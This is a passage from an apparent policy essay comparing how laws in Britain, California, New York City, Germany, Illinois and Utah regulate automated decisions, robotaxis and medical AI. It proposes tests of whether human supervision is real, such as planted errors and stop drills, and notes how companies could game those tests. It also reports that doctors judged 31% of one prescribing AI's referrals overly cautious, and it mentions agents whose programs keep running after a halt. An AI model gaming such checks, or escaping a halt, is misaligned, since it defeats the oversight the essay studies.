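Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records.

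The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, states that the reviewer should consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Helping to design the system does not count as meaningful involvement either.

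The change in the law makes that strict test less burdensome. A company that carefully checks the riskiest 5% of decisions has still automated the other 95%, which would have needed an exception under the old prohibition. Now the company can admit that those decisions are automated and apply the safeguards, so it has less reason to pay someone to approve them unread. But the safeguards are a weak form of supervision because they mostly depend on the affected person objecting, and a rejected job applicant may never suspect that the software misread an answer.

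The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on recruitment, found that most employers thought their software only supported human decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers looked at candidates' scores and chose who went forward, but the evidence indicated that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of weaker candidates. In one case study, a manager trained to review everyone concentrated on candidates the software had marked green and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person made the final click. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

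The regulator could detect token supervision here because it could ask employers how managers used the software and examine the evidence. It also had to judge the quality of human review to decide whether a decision was automated. A regulator enforcing an autonomy restriction that exempts decisions with human involvement must therefore still make that judgement, which is the hardest part of enforcing a supervision condition.

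### California and New York City

California's privacy regulator completed its rules in September 2025. They define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside the definition if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, which would have left businesses much less room to argue that their tools were exempt. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until January 2027 to comply with duties that include giving notice and, with some exceptions, letting people opt out.

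New York City tried a similar approach earlier. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring algorithms to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city takes this to mean that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that said it gave the score the most weight would need an audit.

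For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for evidence of compliance about four months after the law took effect. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City vacancies | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such vacancies | 124 | 4 | 1 |
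| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover.

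Of the employers contacted, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some employers said on their websites that they did not rely solely on the software, which is not enough for an exemption. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. Another said it had stopped using the tools for New York jobs.

The study is good evidence that employers can avoid the law by asserting human discretion, but it cannot show how many did. Employers had another reason not to publish an audit, because one showing bias could help someone sue them for discrimination. Auditors in a companion study said some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Enforcement was also weak. The city's consumer protection department could investigate only after receiving a complaint, and the researchers knew of no complaints.

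The four laws set the boundary in different places.

| Law | When the rule applies | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A machine alone makes a significant decision, or produces a score that largely determines it | Fit within an exception |
| Britain | No person is meaningfully involved in a significant decision | Provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a person in a significant decision | Give notice and usually an opt-out |
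| New York City | A hiring score is the only factor, the weightiest one or the overriding one | Publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants |

In each case, an organisation can avoid duties by showing, or at least claiming, that a person really decided. A legislator could reduce the temptation to overstate people's role by requiring every organisation that uses such software to register it, whatever role people play. The regulator would then know which organisations use the software, but would still have to judge the supervision.

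### Testing whether supervision is real

An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that the reviewer changes. In 2019, the ICO recommended a similar test, under which organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019).

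The second condition matters because a low override rate proves little by itself. At the earlier error rate of one payment in 1,000, a clerk who checks 2,000 payments a week and catches 80% of the errors would have no overrides in about one week in five. Over several months, the attentive clerk would stand out from one who reads nothing. But the regulator would need to know how many errors the agent had made, and the records don't include errors that everyone missed. Companies can also easily game the test by telling reviewers to change a few harmless details each week.

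Inspectors who plant errors themselves know how many there were to catch. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A small test can detect the worst supervision. If an inspector plants ten errors and requires a clerk to catch at least five, a clerk who normally catches one in ten will pass only about once in 600 attempts, while a clerk who catches four in five will fail about once in 160. Distinguishing a clerk who catches four in five from one who catches three in five takes more than fifty planted errors.

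The same method could help a legislator choose between a ban and a supervision condition. In the worked example on firms' incentives, the condition did better as long as less than 60% of supervision was token. Testing 100 randomly chosen companies would show the actual share to within about ten percentage points. But a random sample requires a list of the companies using agents, and New York City had no such list of the companies using hiring software.

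A company that runs its own planted-error tests can make the errors obvious, warn the reviewers, or teach them to recognise the test invoices. Inspectors should therefore design the errors themselves, base them on real frauds, and insert them without warning. They also need a way to block any planted payment that a reviewer misses.

Time per decision is easier to check. If one clerk approved 400 invoices in an hour, each took nine seconds on average, and nobody could have compared the invoice, the order and the bank details in that time. But a long interval doesn't prove that the clerk was paying attention. The clerk may have been at lunch, or the company may have programmed the "approve" button to stay grey for three minutes. A strict minimum time per decision would also waste time on simple cases.

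Staffing ratios show whether careful review was possible. If 400 invoices a day require 20 hours of checking, one clerk cannot do it. An inspector can establish this from payroll records before anything goes wrong. But a company could improve its ratio without improving review by counting employees who have other full-time duties, or by hiring people without the training or authority to refuse a payment.

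In a stop drill, someone orders the agent to halt, and an inspector measures how long it takes and what it leaves unfinished. A company can improve its result by scheduling the drill for a quiet hour or putting its best engineer on duty. Because the drill begins with an order to stop, it also tests only whether the switch works. An inspector would learn more by feeding the monitor signs of a fraud in progress and seeing whether anyone decides to stop the agent.

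Companies find it harder to game several tests at once, because the records have to agree. If a log shows that one clerk spent three minutes on each of 400 invoices in a day, but payroll shows that the clerk worked eight hours, at least 240 of those reviews did not happen as recorded. A regulator could run this kind of check on many companies at low cost, and save planted errors and surprise drills for those whose records conflict or whose agents could do the most harm. It should also test a few companies at random, since those that cheat carefully will keep consistent records.

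## What driverless vehicle rules show

Driverless cars are the closest thing to a real test of the rival approaches, because governments have regulated similar vehicles in different ways. Some require a person on board, some let the car drive alone if staff can help it remotely, and Britain has written a standard of safe driving into law. Self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, have also covered enough miles to show how often they crash.

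SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must stay alert and ready to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on mapped city streets, and needs no human supervision (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 cars.

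### Laws that require a person in the vehicle

New York requires a driver behind the wheel. In September 2026 Tesla launched the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, in six cities in Texas and Florida. Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* that Tesla was testing a version there with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed allowing driverless services outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

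Boston's city council has considered a similar rule. The proposed ordinance would require the city to complete a study and set permit requirements first, and even then every autonomous car would need a human safety operator inside who could intervene. In October 2025 the chair of the committee reviewing it said it needed more work before a vote (Claims Journal, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). A bill in the Massachusetts legislature, backed by the Teamsters union, would require human operators in all autonomous vehicles in the state (Revere Journal, *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, 2025). The governor's office had planned to legalise driverless taxi services through an economic development bill but dropped the provision in spring 2026 after unions objected (Wilkins, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts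 to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026).

Minneapolis came closer to requiring a safety monitor in every robotaxi. Its council passed such an ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it as a "back-door ban" on companies like Waymo. On 15 October 2026 seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The ordinance's supporters say they will try again.

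California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human driver in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds, such as large lorries. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*. The vetoes alone did not allow driverless lorries on the road, because the state's permit rules at the time covered only lighter vehicles.

Frey's description fairly captures the rule's effect. A robotaxi company's main saving is the driver's wage, and the Minneapolis proposal would have made it pay each monitor at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. A company could satisfy the rule only by giving up the driverless service, even though the rule looks like a supervision condition.

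Supporters in Minneapolis and Boston also said they wanted to protect drivers' jobs. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that jobs mattered more than safety in the Minneapolis proposal. Crash figures can't settle whether a city should protect those jobs. But if a council chooses to require an in-car monitor to protect jobs, its choice is not evidence that monitors make the cars safer.

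### Permits, remote supervision and a standard of driving

California approves autonomous vehicles in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. A driverless car must have a communication link to remote staff, and the DMV can suspend a permit if it finds that the cars are unsafe or that the company was dishonest about their safety.

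Germany has had a fuller supervision requirement since 2021. Its law allows Level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in approved areas, but each must have a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who can switch it off or authorise a manoeuvre remotely. The supervisor need not watch continuously. If the car cannot continue without breaking traffic rules, for example because a lorry is blocking the only lane it may use, it stops safely, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. If the car loses its connection to the supervisor, it must bring itself to a safe state. The law sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor.

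Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for authorised vehicles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The company behind the technology is responsible for how the car drives. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. Reed and colleagues note that it provides for certification before use and for what amounts to a driving test, so its controls don't apply only after bad results. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to permit some passenger services earlier.

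| Place | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | A driver behind the wheel | In force |
| Boston | A safety operator in each car | Proposed; not ready for a vote in October 2025 |
| Minneapolis | A safety monitor in each robotaxi | Vetoed; override failed in October 2026 |
| California, heavy vehicles | A human driver | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |
| California, cars | Staged permits and a link to remote staff | In force |
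| Germany | A remote technical supervisor | In force since 2021 |
| Britain | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | Passed in 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 |

### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

The best independent evidence comes from a study IIHS published in July 2026. During the period it covers, companies had to report even trivial collisions to the federal safety regulator, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police.

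Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same four cities had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate per mile was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 76% that reflects only the role of chance in a count as small as 64. Injury crashes were 81% lower and single-vehicle crashes 85% lower.

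Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the average human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. At the average human rate it would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable to the police.

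Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five areas. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, excluding freeways. The counts below follow from its published rates and reductions.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
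| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human estimate. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human figure to account for the 32% that a national study estimates go unreported. If people in Phoenix or San Francisco report a larger share of their crashes than the study estimates, the true reduction is smaller. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, where unreported human crashes would make its cars look worse than they are.

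The peer-reviewed studies are older. Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles in a 2024 study and 56.7 million in a 2025 study. In the later study, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96% (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and crashes causing serious injury or worse fell by 85%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 99%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks part of this by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports to the federal regulator. Because that method does not use mileage, it cannot measure crash rates, but its results point in the same direction for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

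Another comparison, over 25.3 million miles, used insurance claims instead of crash reports. It found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars with modern safety aids, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo worked on the comparison with the insurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent either, but at least the claims have to come from someone other than Waymo.

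This evidence covers one company on selected city roads. Other companies do not have to publish their mileage, and IIHS says nobody can tell how often their cars crash. Deaths are also too rare to assess separately. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths at that rate.

Most of the comparisons also use average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Britain sets a higher standard, that of a careful driver. But if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than careful drivers.

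The figures do not show how much safer or more dangerous the same cars would be with a monitor inside, which is what New York and Minneapolis need to know. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened with a person supervising, but Waymo does not publish how many miles its cars drove under supervision. The types of crash suggest the benefit would be limited. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026, by far the largest group. Streetsblog USA reports that in the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so the other driver probably caused many of these collisions by hitting the Waymo from behind, which a monitor can do very little to prevent.

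### Cruise's crash in October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran driverless cars in San Francisco under the same state rules as Waymo. On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over to the kerb, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a minor crash, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

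Remote supervision could hardly have prevented this, because the car moved off again within seconds without waiting for permission. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise to investigate, concluded that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. A human monitor in the car might therefore have prevented the worst of the harm to the woman. This is the best argument for requiring one, although a car that stayed still after hitting a person until someone confirmed that it could move would be safer.

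Cruise then misled its regulators. Many employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials. The DMV said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise commissioned found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging when officials failed to see it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation.

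Federal penalties came later and were small. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the road safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and it paid $500,000 in a criminal case after admitting that it had filed a false report. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

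California's permit system responded quickly once the DMV had the facts, without banning Waymo, whose cars had not caused the crash. But regulators relied on Cruise to tell them about the failure. A rule on AI agents would have the same weakness if only the company under investigation held logs. Britain's offence of withholding safety information is a sensible response to this weakness.

### The San Francisco power cut

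On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. During the power cut there were so many requests at once that replies were delayed. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without trouble.

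Waymo's remote staff do not normally drive the cars. When a car cannot determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends them a query and uses the answer while continuing to drive itself. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise had reported one for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023, while The New York Times counted 1.5 workers for every car. The newspaper included operations staff in general, so staffing ratios depend heavily on which workers are included.

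Cruise had more staff per car than Waymo but was not safer. A legal minimum number of staff per car could penalise a company for building cars that need less help.

An average ratio also doesn't show how long cars wait in an emergency. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. The questions occupy about eight people at any moment, so with a team of 12, if questions arrive at random, the average car waits less than two seconds for someone to take its question. Then a power cut raises the rate to four questions for each hour of driving. The team can answer at most 1,440 questions an hour, and the cars would ask 4,000 if they kept moving. Because cars stop while they wait, the typical car drives for 15 minutes and then waits nearly 27 minutes for a reply.

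The company would need more than 33 people to keep up, nearly three times its normal team, and would have to find them within minutes. A staffing ratio based on ordinary days fails when supervision is most useful, because one event makes all the cars need help at once. A regulator would do better to require the company to keep waiting times acceptable in a simulated power cut, and let it decide how.

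In response, Waymo chose to increase its cars' autonomy. It said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was small, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This change is reasonable if the cars handle those junctions well, since each unnecessary check delays help for another car that may need it. But Waymo also saves money by answering fewer questions, so a regulator should ask for evidence from the 7,000 crossings before accepting the change.

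Crash statistics miss this kind of failure almost completely, because a car can block a fire engine without touching anything and its company's record will still look excellent. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the power cut and the traffic jams on 4 July 2026 that added to public concern. After these events, lawmakers turned to the blocking itself. Proposed federal standards would require robotaxis to keep clear of emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). California will fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The Californian fine is an outcome rule that is easy to enforce because the fire crew can time the delay, but 30 minutes is a long time at a fire.

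### Where driverless services launched

Waymo's driverless service has been open to the public in Phoenix since 2020, according to IIHS. It opened in San Francisco in 2022, in Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, in Austin in 2024. None of these cities requires a person in the car. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. New York and Boston had no driverless taxi service.

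This pattern doesn't prove that the laws made the difference, because the early cities also have mild winters. Boston, Chicago and Minneapolis get snow, and Waymo (2026) reported that it was still testing its newest system in some of the country's snowiest cities in February 2026. Minneapolis has no monitor requirement in force, yet Waymo was still testing there in October with people behind the wheel and had not begun to take customers. Chicago is also waiting, partly because of the law. Shepherd (2026) reported in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* that Waymo's cars were mapping the city in November while a bill to permit a driverless pilot was stalled in the state legislature.

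New York provides better evidence because it is the country's largest market, so market size cannot explain its lack of a driverless service. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying the state on both driverless cars and insurance in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Tesla put a driver in each of its New York cars in the same month that it was running cars without drivers in Texas and Florida. The legal requirement is the obvious reason for the difference, although Tesla might have begun with drivers in a new and difficult city anyway.

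Politics is harder to separate from the law because it shapes the law. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's failure there to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. These opponents could have found another way to obstruct Waymo if no law had required a driver. Understanding AI reports that San Francisco's supervisors would have restricted driverless cars if they could, but California gives that power to the state, whose governor supported the technology. Waymo grew in San Francisco despite local opposition, which suggests that legal authority has an effect of its own.

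Legal permission alone was not enough to put driverless services on the road in Germany. The law allowed them from 2021, but at the end of 2025 Volkswagen's robotaxi business, MOIA, was still testing in Hamburg with safety drivers. A requirement for a person in the car can by itself prevent a driverless service, but allowing one under supervision does not guarantee it, because the company still needs a working driverless car.

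### From cars to general-purpose agents

A driverless car has the narrow task of getting from one place to another without hitting anything or breaking traffic law, and its operator can confine it to mapped streets. Reed and colleagues point out that rules for vehicles depend on testing and certification specific to driving, which makes it hard to draw general conclusions from them. The same general-purpose agent might book travel and rewrite a company's software. No single test would cover both, and an examiner could not list in advance everything a customer might ask for.

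Harm on the road is also unusually easy to measure. Crashes are visible, police and insurers record how often human drivers have them, and regulators can compare human and driverless crash rates per mile. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how often office workers leak confidential files or delete the wrong database. An AI agent's mistake in office work may also stay hidden for months while other companies' agents repeat it.

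Finally, a car can usually stop. A stationary car is normally much less dangerous than a moving one and gives remote staff time to think, though a Cruise car did harm by moving after it had stopped, and Waymo cars caused trouble by standing still. By contrast, halting an agent halfway through transferring a company's customer records to a new system may leave the records in a worse state than letting it finish. The agent may also have started other programs that carry on after it stops.

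The invoice agent is more like a car than like a general-purpose agent. Its task is narrow, the company can count its wrong payments, and an unreleased payment can wait until the clerk is free. The company that runs it can therefore learn from the power cut. If the company's largest supplier changed banks and several hundred invoices arrived with new account details on the same morning, the agent would send all of them to a clerk who normally checks 20 a day. The payments would be late, but the greater danger is that the clerk would approve them unread to clear the queue.

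## What each rule costs innovation, with evidence from medicine

A rule on autonomy can hold back innovation in three ways. Some products never exist, because no company expects to earn back the cost of complying. Others arrive late, and people go without them until then. Sometimes developers switch to a design that the law burdens less. New York has no driverless taxis, but its rule has probably delayed them rather than prevented them, since companies developed the cars in other states.

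The best evidence on how much these rules hold back innovation comes from medicine. American regulators have moved dozens of medical device types to lighter approval rules, and Illinois and Utah have recently taken nearly opposite approaches to AI in health care.

### The reward for making autonomy safer

At the earlier figures of 400 invoices a day and €1.50 per check, approving every payment costs the invoice company €600 a day. Suppose a developer improves its agent so that only 20 payments a day need checking. If the supervision condition takes account of the improvement, the company's cost falls to €30 a day, so the developer could charge up to €570 a day more for the safer agent. If the law requires a person to approve every payment, the cost stays at €600, and the developer can still charge something for fewer errors but nothing for savings on checks.

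A developer could still do the research and use it to persuade legislators to lift the restriction. But if the developer succeeded, its competitors could enter the market without having paid for the evidence. A restriction in one state leaves the reward for the research in place elsewhere, so the loss is greatest when a large country or many states adopt the same rule.

A supervision condition keeps the reward but adds a running cost. Part of that cost, like the clerk's time, grows with use. The rest, such as writing a safety plan, building a monitor and hiring an auditor, is similar for every company. If these fixed costs came to €200,000 a year, they would add 20 cents per task for a company running a million tasks a year and €20 per task for one running 10,000.

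Outcome rules cost companies little at the start, which helps small ones enter the market, although some can take the risk only because they could never pay for the harm. A restriction on highly capable, general systems would not affect most small companies. Its safe harbour for narrow systems would also steer developers towards specialised tools, as Aguirre intends.

### Illinois and AI therapy

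The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025, after both chambers passed it unanimously, according to Southern Illinois Now. It requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public in Illinois, including through AI. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they need the client's written consent if they record or transcribe a session.

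Only the rule on treatment plans depends on human review. A chatbot may not conduct therapy even if a psychologist watches the whole conversation and can step in at any moment, so this part of the law clearly restricts autonomy. A developer that made its chatbot much safer still could not sell it as therapy in Illinois.

The state's association of social workers said the law allowed for "thoughtful innovation". That is fair for office software. The Act also exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. It does not specify whether a chatbot can count as self-help material, but a company might be tempted to change only its product's description, which would do little for safety.

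Utah regulates similar products differently, through a 2025 law that limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these standards gave companies "a defined path" to offer such tools. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the office's first agreement to relax state rules for a company was for ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers.

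### Utah's staged loosening

Utah's AI office can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. In January 2026 the startup Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. Its AI may not renew controlled substances or change a dose.

On 5 October 2026 another startup, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adult patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a preapproved set of topical treatments. Supervision loosens in three stages, according to the company's announcement as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

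| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | None stated |

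ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples in the last stage, while the company and the state's guidance say monthly. To advance, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious adverse events. Because the earlier stages have minimum lengths, sampling cannot begin before 28 December 2026. If a severe adverse event occurs, doctors must go back to approving every prescription.

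Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour and takes three minutes to review a renewal. Each review would cost $7.50, so Doctronic would lose money on every renewal if a doctor reviewed them all. Reviewing one in ten would cut the average cost to 75 cents per renewal. The loosening would therefore give a company in this position a strong reason to prove that its system is safe, an incentive that a ban removes.

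It also has a reason to make its results look good, and small trials can produce good results by chance. An AI system that doctors would agree with 90% of the time in the long run still has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3%. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne cream, and the state says it demands more evidence as the possible harm increases. But a high agreement rate means little unless the doctors also catch errors planted to test whether they are paying attention.

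### Results and complaints from Utah

Before the Doctronic pilot had produced results, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The figures from the first five months were lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew the other 28% and referred them to a doctor, and doctors called 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

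Of every 100 requests, the AI would have approved about two that neither doctor would have approved on the information it had gathered. It also referred about nine that a doctor considered straightforward. The choice of measure matters because 91% would miss the target Utah set for Nolla and 97% would meet it. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, though the state has started an independent review. The State of Utah said in a presentation that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

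About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. An outside test had found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

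Doctors objected early on. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, and the board said it had learned of the pilot only once it was running. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about a later phase, when the AI would authorise renewals independently.

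The state has since formed a working group with the board, removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and made it harder for Doctronic to advance. Originally, Doctronic could leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 in each group of medications, so a good record on blood pressure pills no longer counts towards antidepressants. The change is sensible, but it may keep less common drugs under full review for a long time.

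Pharmacists raise more practical concerns. Drug Topics (2026) points out that patients must go online and photograph their old prescription labels, which may exclude people uncomfortable with technology. The legal position is also uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

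Utah's monthly reports give legislators some basis for tightening or relaxing the rules. Illinois will not get comparable figures from its law, because the Act does not require anyone to measure its effects. Such reporting is an advantage of permitting autonomy under supervision, though it depends on the state checking what companies report.

### Medical devices moved to lighter rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, generally need little more than factory registration. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence and full approval before sale. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

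The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used these moves to estimate how much the heavier rules had held back innovation. He compared each type before and after its move with similar types that had not moved. To avoid a misleading comparison, he used three control groups: devices with similar past records, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA moved only later.

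| Change | Device types | Innovation | Firms new to devices | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II | 12 | Patents and new device submissions rose by 140% to more than 300% | Up about 600% | No significant change |
| Class II to I | 56 | Patents rose modestly | Up 72% | Fell significantly |

The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discussed an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler estimated that moving from Class III to II added 15 patents a year to a base of eight, and 2.3 new devices to a base of 0.5. Fiedler called the safety results for that change "mixed" and "somewhat noisy", so they are weak evidence that lighter rules did no harm. When devices moved from Class II to I, the price of outpatient procedures using them fell by 32%, though Rogers had price data for only 15 of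 the 56 device types.

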